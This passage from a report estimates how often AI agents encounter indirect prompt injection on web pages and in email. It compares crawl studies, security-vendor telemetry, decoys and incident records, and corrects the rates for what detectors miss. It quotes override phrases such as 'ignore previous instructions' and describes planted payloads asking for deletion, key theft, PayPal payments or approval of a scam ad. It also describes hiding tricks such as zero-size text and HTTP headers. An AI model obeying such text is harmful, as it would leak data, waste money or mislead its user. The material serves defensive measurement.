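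Trained detectors would have cost too much to run on a billion pages, so the researchers searched for fixed phrases. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from papers, industry reports and attack demonstrations. They swapped in other wordings, such as "commands" for "instructions", to get 3,963 phrases. Their search algorithm looks for all the phrases in one pass through a page, so a longer list adds little to the cost.

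| Stage | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | | 1.2 billion | 24.8 million |
| Matched a phrase | 27,860 | 20,350 | 999 |
| Confirmed as planted instructions | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Confirmed share of matches | 43% | 48% | 29% |

The researchers counted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to a model, not if the page just quoted or explained one, as a tutorial or news story about prompt injection might. For each match, they saved a window of 1,000 characters around the phrase and recorded where the phrase appeared in the server's response. They grouped matches with the same phrase, surrounding text and position to judge repeated text only once. They then inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what common false positives looked like, and gave similar matches the same label. For harder cases, they opened representative pages in a browser, and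 they read the remaining matches one by one.

HTTP headers were the only place where the researchers accepted every match without checking it, because no standard header would contain such a phrase. Headers held 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed instances. The other 6,667 came from 22,452 matches outside headers, so about 70% of those matches were false alarms. An operator who searches its own logs for these phrases and reports the raw matches could therefore overstate the true number more than threefold.

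Two reviewers each checked a separate part of the matches and compared judgements on a sample of 200 entries from each part. The paper explains how they settled disagreements but doesn't report how often they disagreed, so the error in the 12,075 figure is unknown. That error is probably small compared with the number of instructions that a phrase search misses.

### Rates per page and per host

Of 1.2 billion pages, 9,676 were affected, or 8.1 per million (one in about 124,000). Of 24.8 million hosts, 285 were affected, or 11.5 per million (one in about 87,000).

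The two rates are close only because the affected hosts have an average of 34 affected pages each. If every affected page had been on a different host, the host rate would have been about 390 per million.

Concentration also makes the page rate less certain, despite its large numerator. The host rate is based on 285 roughly independent cases, which gives a 95% range of about 10 to 13 per million. Including or missing one or two hosts can change the page rate a lot. For example, one text that asks for a story on some topic appeared on 1,463 pages of two hosts. If the crawl had missed those two hosts, the page rate would have been up to 15% lower and the host rate almost the same.

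### The extra records from Censys and Shodan

Common Crawl finds pages mainly through links, sitemaps and feeds, so it can miss servers that nothing links to. The researchers therefore also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines that scan the internet by IP address and store what each server returns. They retrieved 3,346 records containing at least one of the phrases and confirmed 3,312 of them. Adding these to the 12,075 gives the combined corpus of 15,387 instructions.

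The extra records cannot be used to measure prevalence because the researchers retrieved only records that matched, so they have no count of the server responses without a match. The records also describe servers found by scanning, and an agent would never reach many of these through a search or a link. Dividing the 2,042 hosts in the combined corpus by the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl would give 82 per million, seven times the actual rate in the crawl.

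An order to repeat a fixed string indefinitely appeared on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the combined corpus. An X-LLM header appeared on 1,017 hosts, with almost the same number of instances as the order, so the header probably contained the order. The crawl found only 285 affected hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 came from Censys and Shodan. A single operator or piece of software may have put the order on all 1,018 hosts.

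The combined corpus is still useful for describing the requests in planted instructions, because the extra records raised the number of distinct texts from 283 to 363.

### What the instructions ask for

To sort the 15,387 instructions by aim, the researchers used a small language model to group texts with similar meanings. Two people then labelled each group without a preset list of categories. An instruction could receive several labels, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

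| Aim | Instances | Share | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | Start the job application with a set phrase |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | Treat this page as the authoritative source |
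| Data theft | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

Nearly all the disruptive instructions are requests for useless output, such as printing the word "cabbage" five million times. Only 157, from 24 hosts, contain commands that could do damage, such as deleting files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine target the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four target secrets such as keys. Some of these attempts are probably jokes, since one is a request to email a copy of the prompt data together with a limerick about cheese.

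Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, and data protection and bot detection as defensive, but the two are hard to separate. One site owner tells models to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. The main targets across the corpus are programs that collect data for AI companies, and a site owner may see spoiling their output as self-defence.

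An agent working for a user would receive the same text, though, and replacing its summary with random numbers would harm that user. Whether an instruction counts as hostile depends on the effect of obeying it, so an operator has to decide which effects matter. That choice changes π by a factor of more than 50. The next table applies three definitions to the office assistant described earlier, which opens 75 web pages a day, or 18,750 in a working year.

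| What counts as hostile | Pages in the combined corpus | Most it could be per million pages crawled | The assistant would open one such page about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and damaging commands | 151 | 0.13 | 420 years |
| These, plus reputation manipulation | 1,408 | 1.2 | 45 years |
| These, plus all other disruption | 8,578 | 7.1 | 7.5 years |

The rates are upper limits for the instructions the search confirmed, because they assume that every page in the combined corpus came from Common Crawl and that no page falls under two aims. The rate for all hostile text could be higher, since the search could only find instructions that used its phrases. The last column also assumes that the assistant's pages resemble a random sample of the crawl, but agents mostly open pages that a search engine ranks highly, and the study found lower rates on the most popular sites.

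An operator concerned only with leaks and destruction would use the first row, which makes the web look like a very small source of untargeted risk. An operator whose agent compares products for customers has reason to use the second, because planted instructions that move a page to the top of a comparison cause the harm that operator fears. Either operator would then multiply the chosen figure by r and s. Models in the same study seldom followed the instructions they were shown.

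### Who wrote them

For the Common Crawl set alone, the researchers sorted the instructions by author.

| Author | Instances | Pages | Hosts | Affected pages per million crawled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 | 6.2 |
| People who supply a platform's listings, such as job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 | 1.7 |
| Visitors, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 | 0.1 |

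The large share from site operators fits the aims above, since a site owner who objects to AI companies has a reason to write instructions for their crawlers.

The figure of 0.1 per million for visitors is calculated over all pages, including those where visitors cannot post. Wettig and colleagues estimated that comment sections and forums make up 8.3% of the web's text. If they also made up 8.3% of the pages crawled, and all 127 affected pages were among them, the rate on such pages would be about 1.3 per million. This estimate is rough because a forum's share of text can differ from its share of pages, and because many comments appear under news articles. It is still below the rate for text that site operators write.

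Visitors' instructions were also more widely spread, accounting for about 1% of the affected pages but 28% of the affected hosts, since each is typically one person's comment on one site. A list of known bad hosts would do little to protect an agent that reads a few pages on many forums.

Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, so it lacks most social media. Google gives LinkedIn, Facebook and X as examples. Strangers post most freely on such sites, so the 1.8% cannot be assumed to hold there. Rates on Moltbook were hundreds of times higher, even at the low estimate of 0.083%, though a forum built for agents is an extreme case in the other direction.

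### A few texts, many copies

Much of the corpus consists of the same few texts with small changes, such as a story that is about a tiger on one page and a unicorn on another. The researchers replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouped instructions whose words overlapped by more than 75%. This gave 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all instances and 144 appear only once. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

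Five of the ten most widespread templates each appear on only one or two hosts, but together they make up 28% of the corpus. Because one person can remove a thousand copies at once, the shares in the table of aims are less stable than they appear from their counts, particularly for reputation manipulation. More than a third of that category is a single text, repeated on 540 pages of one host, that instructs models to trust no other source.

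The search method also shaped the results. The researchers report that 99% of the instructions try to override the model's current task. That figure must be mostly due to the phrase list, which was built around wording such as "ignore all previous instructions". A page that politely asks an AI reader to recommend a certain hotel would match none of the phrases. The 99% therefore describes the corpus well but is weak evidence of how attackers on the web usually write.

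The researchers have published the texts and their labels, but other researchers must apply to see the web addresses. An operator can search its own logs for the published texts, which is informative if it runs enough agents. One office assistant would open 0.15 affected pages a year on average. A thousand would open 18.75 million pages a year, and the search should find about 150 affected ones. If it finds ten, or two thousand, the operator's agents read a different part of the web from the one Common Crawl samples, and the operator should use its own rate.

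### Google's scan

Google published its search of Common Crawl in April 2026, the same month as the study by Khodayari and colleagues. Both began with a phrase search. Google then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of the suspicious text in the matches and whether that text fit the document's narrative. Finally, people reviewed the classified results.

A model at the second stage can sort far more candidates than two reviewers could read, but it introduces an error that is hard to detect. If Gemini wrongly classed a real injection as part of an article, the reviewers may never have looked at it again. The text it was judging had also been written to influence models like it. Khodayari and colleagues cite that risk, along with cost, as a reason for caution about model-based detectors.

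Google classed only two of the kinds of instruction it found, data theft and destruction, as malicious. That category is much narrower than the other study's "offensive" one. For example, an order to print a word millions of times would probably be a prank under Google's scheme, but the other study classes it as offensive disruption. Comparing the "offensive" share in one study with the "malicious" share in the other would therefore make the studies seem to disagree, when they may be describing similar pages.

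The attacks Google found were simple. Its example of data theft came from a site author who was running an experiment, and it thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant number of advanced attacks, even though security researchers had published working methods for stealing data in 2025. The most elaborate text it describes promoted a business and seemed to come from an automated tool for search optimisation. A commercial tool could increase exposure because it can put its text on every customer's site at once.

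Google published no count of pages, matches or confirmed injections, so nobody can calculate prevalence from its scan. It reported that malicious cases rose by 32% in three months, but without a starting number, that could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands.

Both studies found many pranks and protests and very few attempts at theft. Because both searched the same archive with similar phrases, their agreement provides less support than two independent searches would. Skilled attackers would avoid wording that scanners look for, so a phrase search tends to find the least skilled authors. Google acknowledges that its approach may miss uncommon wording, and its finding of low sophistication applies only to the attacks that such a search can catch.

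### Headers in a newer crawl

Signals Corps, a company that sells security software for AI agents, searched only the HTTP headers in a later snapshot, from September 2026. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) looked through 217 million responses, a tenth of that snapshot, for any header written for an AI system, whatever its wording. She found such headers on 7,959 sites.

Almost all of these headers were harmless. On 7,271 sites they pointed agents to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, which describes a site for language models. Another 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classed the visitor as an AI bot. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. One was an instruction to answer "meow", according to ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*.

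The figure of nearly 8,000 sites therefore measures how many site owners write to AI agents and has almost no bearing on π. At most eight sites in the sample attempted an injection that was neither a pointer nor a prank. One case the scan found was AgentPwn, a research project whose header told agents to run a command as part of a supposed security check. The command downloads a legitimate tool that looks for exposed passwords and reports on them, as ilSoftware.it explains, but an agent that obeyed would still have run a stranger's code.

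A pointer can matter indirectly, because an agent that follows it reads another file from the same unknown author. Signals Corps also scanned those files and found injection attempts in two of the llms.txt responses from 113,457 sites.

Andrews reported 30 sites, far fewer than the other study, which confirmed 7,887 instructions in headers on about 1,640 hosts. Several differences explain the gap.

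- Most of the 1,640 hosts came from Censys and Shodan. In Common Crawl, site operators had planted instructions on 179 hosts, and only operators control headers, so at most 179 hosts could have had them there.
- Andrews's sample was 18% as large. Her 30 sites come to 0.14 per million responses, and 179 hosts come to 0.15 per million addresses.
- The 7,887 is a count of instances, not sites. The 5,408 header instances in the crawl came to at least 30 per host.

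The two results are compatible when compared like for like. The two rates match less closely than they appear to, because some of the 179 hosts had instructions only in their pages, and because a smaller sample finds proportionally more sites (one page is enough to reveal a site that sends the header everywhere). The counting rules also differed. Khodayari and colleagues counted any header with a listed phrase, including those meant to keep scrapers away, while Andrews separated protests and warnings from injection attempts. The snapshots are eleven months apart, so some owners may have added or removed headers in between.

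Counting keyword matches without reading them would have inflated her total. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched her keywords but had nothing to do with AI, and a detector that checked only header names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them.

In Signals Corps's tests, Claude models working in Anthropic's coding agent came across test headers during ordinary tasks, such as checking that a site was up. An agent whose tool returns only page text would not see headers, and excluding the 5,408 header instances from the crawl figures lowers the rate of confirmed instructions from 10.1 to 5.6 per million pages.

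## Security telemetry, decoys and incident reports

A crawl of public pages misses hostile text in private mailboxes and doesn't show how often agents read the hostile text it finds. Security companies, AI developers and people who keep incident records learn about attacks in other ways, each of which measures something different.

| Source | What enters the count | Denominator | Who is left out |
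|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendors' web data | Pages that a vendor's detector flags | Rarely published | Sites the vendor never checks, and text its detector misses |
| Detectors inside AI products | Prompts or fetched text that a filter flags | Everything the filter checked | Firms without the filter, and attacks it misses |
| Decoys | Whatever strangers send to a bait mailbox, page or server | Messages received, or days of operation | Attackers who pick a particular victim or recognise the bait |
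| Bug bounty reports | Flaws that researchers report and a company accepts | None | Criminals, and products with no bounty |
| Public incident records | Attacks that someone noticed, traced and made public | None | Everyone who missed the attack or kept quiet |

Most published figures in these categories come from companies that sell protection against prompt injection, which gives them a reason to make the threat look large. Their examples of real attacks are still useful, and so are the statements they make against their own interest.

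### Unit 42's web telemetry

Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and AI security products. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) analyses planted instructions in the company's telemetry, the data its security systems gather. The team identified 22 techniques for hiding or wording these instructions and reported the most common kinds.

| Classified by | Most common | Second | Third |
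|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Irrelevant output, 28.6% | Data destruction, 14.2% | Getting past an AI content reviewer, 9.5% |
| Delivery | Visible text, 37.8% | Text inside HTML attributes, 19.8% | Text that the page's styling switches off, 16.9% |
| Wording | Social engineering, such as posing as an administrator, 85.2% | Fake data syntax, 7.0% | Several languages, 2.1% |

These are all shares of the attacks found. Unit 42 did not publish how many pages it checked or how many had planted instructions, so π cannot be estimated from the study. It also did not say whether the pages came from its own crawling or from customers' browsing, which would be closer to what an office agent reads.

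Unit 42 must have classified at least 250 items. Its chart of wording has categories at 1.8% and 2.1%, which differ by at least one item and, allowing for rounding, by at most 0.4 percentage points. But a quarter of the pages had more than one planted instruction, and one had 24. If the shares count instructions rather than pages, that one page could account for most of the 9.5% aimed at content reviewers.

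The page with 24 instructions was an advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Unit 42 reported it in December 2025 as the first real attempt it had seen to get a scam past an AI ad reviewer. The hidden text posed as new system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already validated the ad, and repeated the word "APPROVED". The author used a different trick for each copy, including zero-size text, off-screen text, encoded text that a script decoded after a delay, and the same instruction in several languages, so one copy could still reach the reviewer if a filter caught the other 23.

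Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad reviewer. This is believable, since the company would gain from announcing one. The intended victim also matters to an exposure estimate. A shopping agent that opened the page would encounter a hostile instruction written for a different system, and its user would be harmed only if the agent repeated the claim that the product was approved.

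Unit 42's results differ from those of the crawl by Khodayari and colleagues in ways that affect both r and L. About 38% of Unit 42's instructions were visible text, compared with roughly 2% in the crawl study's combined corpus, so an agent that reads screenshots could encounter far more instructions than the crawl data indicate. Destructive commands made up 14.2% in Unit 42's data and about 1% in the corpus. The corpus contains thousands of copies of a few protests against AI companies, which lowers the share of everything else. Unit 42 may also have selected for malicious sites, since its products are designed to block them.

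Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it could rarely see whether an attack worked. It therefore rated an instruction to "delete your database" as critical, even though few agents that read web pages can delete one. Other attackers tried to get agents to buy a subscription, donate through a payment link, or send $5,000 by PayPal, which an agent with access to its user's payment details could do.

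### Forcepoint's ten payloads

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live sites found by Forcepoint, another security company. Its researchers searched for four trigger phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "If you are an LLM".

| What the text asks for | Where it is | Sewani's label |
|---|---|---|
| Send the secret API key, and do not reveal "the flag" | HTML comment | Theft of API keys |
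| Refuse to answer for copyright reasons, and write a poem about corn | Switched-off block | Denial of service |
| Visit the site's administration page for a "security assessment" | HTML comment | Unauthorised navigation |
| Send users to the site | One-pixel, near-transparent text | Traffic hijacking |
| Credit the site's author, mention his consulting, and add the word "cows" | Switched-off paragraph | Output hijacking |
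| Run a command that deletes a directory | Visible text | Data destruction |
| Send $5,000 by PayPal | HTML comment | Financial fraud |
| Change the output, possibly as a test | Visually hidden paragraph | Output hijacking |
| Refuse to respond, using a fake Anthropic control code | HTML comment | Denial of service |
| Donate through a Stripe payment link | Metadata | Financial fraud |

Several of the ten that Sewani treats as attacks have innocent explanations. "Flag" is the usual word for the secret that players look for in hacking competitions, so the text about the API key may belong to a puzzle. The comment with the fake control code is labelled "AI funnies". The poem about corn looks like a site owner's protest, and a site that sends AI visitors to its own administration page may be trying to catch bots. An agent that obeyed some of these would still annoy its user, but only four of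 the ten are direct requests for secrets, money or the deletion of files.

The list has no denominator either. Forcepoint did not publish how many pages it searched, how many matched, or how it chose these ten. The site asking for $5,000 is also on Unit 42's list, so combining the two lists would count it twice.

Sewani concludes from the shared wording on several sites that attackers have organised tools. But copying would produce the same pattern, and the 363 templates in the crawl study showed that site owners do copy these texts. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Forcepoint and Google findings and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

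The list is more useful as a check on r. Five of the ten texts are in comments or metadata, so an agent that reads stripped text would not receive them. Only one, the command to delete a directory, would appear in a screenshot.

### Check Point and Lakera

Some companies sell filters that check text before an AI model reads it. Data from these filters reflects real exposure more closely than a crawl does, because the filters process what people and programs send to models. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May, which implies about 0.2% in March.

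Check Point counted long payloads and inferred that many were indirect, because attacks that arrive in documents or web pages tend to be longer. The 1% figure therefore isn't a rate of indirect prompt injection, since it would also include a person pasting a long jailbreak into a chatbot. It could also be a share of large prompts rather than of all prompts, because Check Point illustrates the rise with a chart of detection rates by payload size.

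If 1% of all prompts carried a hostile instruction, that would be more than 1,000 times the rate in the crawl, which was eight planted instructions per million addresses. A prompt can contain many web pages, which would explain some of the gap. Direct attacks on chatbots, customers testing the filter they had just bought, and false alarms could explain much of the rest. A new version of the detector or one large new customer could also produce a fivefold rise in two months without a change in attackers' behaviour.

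Lakera, which sells a similar filter, analysed 30 days of activity in the last quarter of 2025. It combined traffic from its customers' applications with attacks in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which players try to trick AI agents. Because attacking is the aim of the game, including it raises the number of attacks and changes the mix. Lakera's published summary gives no total for either source.

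Nearly 60% of the attacks Lakera saw tried to extract the system prompt, compared with only nine of the 15,387 planted instructions in the web corpus. This suggests that Lakera's data mostly come from people typing into chatbots. Most of its examples are also of this kind, such as a request to imagine being "a developer reviewing the system configuration". Lakera also found that indirect attacks needed fewer attempts than direct ones, which is relevant to s but doesn't show how many agents encounter indirect attacks.

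Check Point's and Lakera's figures should not count as two independent sources. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agent Attacks in Q4 2025 Signal New Risks for 2026* quotes a Check Point spokesman presenting Lakera's data.

### The 340% figure

Many articles about prompt injection mention a 340% rise in a year. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, attributes the figure to a report by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that publishes security standards. According to Kelly, the report also found that about two-thirds of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours and that over 80% of attempts were indirect.

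The Center for Internet Security's own announcements do not support these attributions. Its press release of 1 April, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), contains none of the three figures. The summary published with the Center's *Prompt Injections* (2026) calls the attacks "likely an increasing threat" to state and local governments. It bases this on governments' wide use of AI, AI's weaknesses and attackers' intentions, and cites publicly available reporting for the claim that attackers are testing the method.

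Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* covers the same report but doesn't mention a 340% rise. It reports growth in adoption instead. In a survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

The same percentage appears in Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026*, which describes an analysis of more than 10,000 AI security incidents, and it also circulates as a rise in financial losses. It probably spread by copying, since it is used for both attempts and losses. Nobody who repeats the figure gives a starting count, so an operator should leave it out of an estimate.

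Investigators can also time only the attacks they eventually discover, so the late-detection claim counts undiscovered attacks in neither the two-thirds nor the total.

### Attempts against developers' own agents

AI developers could measure the encounter rate more directly than anyone else, because their systems process everything their agents read. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI in earlier sections are success rates in tests, and Google's 32% rise in malicious text comes from repeated scans of a crawl archive. None of these is a count of the attack attempts that deployed agents encounter per session.

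Such a count would replace three uncertain quantities, N, π and r, with one measurement. The crawl suggests that at most 7.1 pages per million contain disruptive or more harmful text. The office agent that Chang and colleagues studied averaged 1.8 page fetches per session, which would mean at most about 13 encounters per million sessions that fetch pages. If a developer found one encounter in every 1,000 of these sessions, the estimate from the crawl would be too low by a factor of nearly 80. If the developer found fewer than 13 per million, the pages agents read would be safer than a random sample of the web.

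A detector that wrongly flags one clean session in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms per million sessions, far more than the 13 real encounters, so people would have to check a sample of the alerts.

- Count blocked and unblocked attempts together, since a rate of successful attacks alone would hide how often agents are exposed.
- Separate web pages, email and tool output, because each has a different rate.
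- Exclude sessions in which users test the agent with attacks of their own.
- Report how many distinct texts and customers are involved, to show whether a few victims account for most attempts.

The last item would help separate targeted from untargeted attacks. A thousand attempts against one law firm and one attempt against each of a thousand firms give the same average, but they require different estimates.

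### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a system that looks useful to attackers and has no other purpose, so almost all traffic to it is unwanted. Check Point cites a count by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, of around 91,000 attack sessions probing AI model deployments in one quarter. Those attackers contacted servers directly, so the count shows interest in exposed AI systems but does not measure text written for an agent to find.

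A decoy for indirect prompt injection has to be a place where attackers leave text, such as a mailbox, a comment form or a public issue tracker. Zenity Labs instead posted bait for agents on Moltbook, which measured how many agents followed a link, not how many attackers post there.

The earlier inbox estimate can be used to work out how many decoy mailboxes would be enough to detect emails with hostile instructions. If a filter misses 27.1% of phishing and 0.41 phishing emails reach each inbox a year, senders must send about 1.5 to each inbox. A thousand unfiltered decoy mailboxes would then receive about 1,500 phishing emails a year. The expected number of emails with hostile instructions would be 15 if attackers send one for every 100 phishing emails, 1.5 at one per 1,000, and 0.15 at one per 10,000. Receiving none would almost rule out the highest rate, but it would happen 22% of the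 time at the middle one.

Decoy mailboxes avoid the privacy problems of searching employees' mail, but they probably receive less malicious mail, since attackers in the Gmail study targeted inactive accounts far less often than busy ones. An operator can attract more by publishing the decoy addresses where spammers search, but the decoys may then get more than a real employee would receive. Decoys also miss attackers who research a particular victim, so their results apply only to untargeted attacks.

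### Bug bounties

Companies with bug bounties pay outside researchers to report security flaws. SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) cites a 540% rise in valid prompt injection reports from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and its headline calls this a "540% Surge in Attacks". But the reports came from researchers seeking rewards, and their number can rise because more companies include AI products in their programmes, rewards grow, or more researchers learn the technique.

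A single report also doesn't show how many people an attacker reached. Aim Labs' private report of EchoLeak would add one to a count of flaws, although Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Bounty reports can help find channels missing from an operator's list, but they can't be used to estimate N, π or r, because researchers choose what to attack and usually attack their own accounts.

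### Why incident records undercount

Few successful attacks are on public record. Darktrace's *Cómo pueden los ataques de inyección de prompts por correo electrónico* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no reason to understate the number.

*Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025*, from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, attributes a count of more than 90 organisations to the security company CrowdStrike. It describes them as "affected" in one place and as targets in another, but organisations that received an attack should be counted separately from those that lost data to it. It also dates CrowdStrike's report to February 2025, which is too early to cover the whole year.

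These records also include demonstrations. The Center for Internet Security's press release mentions real-world cases in which attackers used prompt injection to steal data, but Help Net Security calls several examples in the Center's report proofs of concept. Kelly describes an assistant that reportedly forwarded a whole client database after reading a supplier's invoice, but names no company, date or original account. Without such details, readers can't check a case or tell whether two accounts describe the same event.

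A genuine entry in an incident database can also represent many encounters. In July 2025, someone inserted a malicious prompt into an update of the Amazon Q coding extension, according to Help Net Security. The prompt instructed the agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data, and Amazon issued a fix two days later. A database would record this as one event, however many developers' agents read the prompt.

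Successful attacks that go unnoticed are probably the largest source of missing cases. A hijacked agent uses its normal tools and its owner's permissions, so a log may show only an ordinary email or web request. Some victims would never notice any harm. For example, a user who books a hotel recommended by a planted instruction may be happy with it. This kind of reputation manipulation was about nine times as common in the crawl study's corpus as data theft and damaging commands combined.

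Victims who notice an attack may have no duty to report it. Data protection laws in many countries require firms to report breaches of personal data, but those rules generally don't cover blocked attempts, unwanted purchases or skewed product comparisons. Firms also have commercial reasons not to disclose attacks on an assistant that customers rely on.

Even honest investigators can identify the wrong cause, since agents also delete the wrong file or email the wrong person when no attacker is involved. A model does not keep instructions separate from other text, so it has no record of which sentences were instructions, and the explanation it gives for its actions may be wrong. The page it read may also have changed by the time someone investigates.

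A count of confirmed incidents is a lower limit on successful attacks, because some attacks are never noticed, traced to an injection, or published, and the losses at each step multiply. Suppose that victims notice one successful attack in five, trace one in four of those to an injection, and publish one in ten of the traced cases. The public record would then contain one successful attack in 200, and five published cases would imply about 1,000 successful attacks. These fractions are invented, and no published study gives real ones. Turning the count into a rate would also require the number of agents in use.

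An operator can reduce the problem for its own agents by keeping the exact input to the model for a few weeks. The log of labels described earlier is enough to count items, but it does not record what an agent read before making a strange payment. With the full text, an investigator can search for an instruction that matches the action, then remove that instruction and rerun the task several times to see whether the action recurs.

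## Correcting a measured rate for what the search missed

Any search for planted instructions flags some harmless text and misses some real instructions. A web crawl also counts every page once, although an agent opens some pages far more often than others. An operator has to correct for all three problems before using a published rate as its own π.

### False alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity is the share of harmless items it correctly passes. When true cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber true detections even if specificity is only slightly below 100%. At the crawl's rate of eight affected pages per million, a detector with 99.9% specificity raises about 125 false alarms for each real case, even if it misses none. Google reported the same problem in its scan, describing an "overwhelming number of false positive detections".

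*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for the share of flags that are real:

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

In this example the share is 0.8%.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect medical tests, and often correct for it with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the measured rate as the true cases that the test finds plus its false alarms:

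measured rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Their example uses a rapid HIV test, which was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people, giving a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate is (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1), or 2.4%, so more than half of the apparent cases were probably false alarms. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate, and about four-fifths of the variance comes from measuring specificity on only 32 people.

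Planted instructions are so rare on the web that uncertainty about a detector's specificity makes the corrected rate useless. The next table assumes that the detector finds 80% of planted instructions, that the true rate is eight per million, and that the operator believes the detector wrongly flags exactly one harmless page in 1,000.

| False alarms it really raises per 1,000 harmless pages | Pages flagged per million | π after the correction |
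|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 906 | −117 per million |
| 1.0 | 1,006 | 8 per million |
| 1.1 | 1,106 | 133 per million |

If the measured false-alarm rate is off by one in 10,000 pages, the estimate moves from 8 to 133 per million pages, or to a negative rate, which is impossible. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, which applies the formula to alarms from industrial machinery, replaces negative results with zero. An operator who did the same with web pages could conclude that the web is clean when the specificity was badly measured. Measuring the false-alarm rate closely enough to estimate π to within about 10% would require testing about 2.4 billion pages known to be harmless, twice as many as the crawl covered.

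The practical answer is to read every match, as Khodayari and colleagues did for matches outside HTTP headers. Reviewers also make mistakes, but only on pages the search has already flagged. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 15,785 matches. If they mistakenly accepted 5% of the harmless matches, about 830 of their 12,075 confirmed instructions would be wrong, or 7%. Some of the 5,408 header matches accepted by rule may also be false, because, as trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* notes, test servers, research systems and copied configurations could all put the listed phrases in a header.

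Reviewing a sample is enough when true cases are common. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, measured how often a web server reports success but sends something other than the page, such as a bot check or an empty frame. Automatic labels gave a rate of 25.5% of successful downloads in the test set. An AI model's review of 300 sampled items lowered the estimate to 20.0%, with a 95% range of 13.3% to 27.7%. A person checked 60 of the model's labels. But a sample of 300 flags from the injection detector in the table would contain about two real cases, too few for a useful estimate.

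### Text that the search could not find

Once people have read every match, specificity is close to 100%, and the correction is to divide the measured rate by sensitivity. If a search with a phrase list catches half of the planted instructions on the pages searched, the crawl's rate of 8.1 per million becomes about 16. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of the list that Khodayari and colleagues used. An operator can test a list on real injections found by other means, such as staff reports. Published demonstrations make a poor test set because the researchers built their list partly from such demonstrations, so the list would look more sensitive than it is. Edwards and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, where the validation data have to resemble the population under study.

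Some hostile text is missing from the collection or is in a form the detector cannot read, and correcting for sensitivity does not account for it.

| Text that a crawl search misses | Reason | How an operator can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar wording | The phrase list does not contain it | Have a model or a person read a sample |
| Other languages | The list is mainly English | Translate the list into the languages the agent reads |
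| Text inside images | The search reads only text | Run text recognition on the agent's screenshots |
| Pages behind logins, and most social media | The crawler does not fetch them | Search the agent's own inputs |
| Text that a script adds | The crawler may not run scripts | Load the page in a browser |
| Cloaked text | The site does not send it to the crawler | Search the agent's own inputs |

Google says that people have planted instructions on social media, but has left them for a separate study.

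Crawlers also count some pages without receiving their main content. Zhang tried 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a simple downloader and with a full browser. Servers refused the downloader on 21.5% of the pages, and 43.5% of those refused pages returned a success code to the browser. Automatic labeling marked 20.9% of the successful downloads as missing the page's main content. If a fifth of the crawl's pages were also missing their main content, the rate per page read would be about 10 per million instead of 8.1. The real adjustment is probably smaller, because a header reaches the crawler even when the page body does not. Common Crawl's software may also get different responses than Zhang's downloader did.

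An agent's browser also gives a skewed view of the web. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared automated visits with people's visits and found tracking activity that occurred only in the agents' visits. To learn what an agent receives, its operator should therefore test with the agent's own browser, settings and network.

### Cloaking

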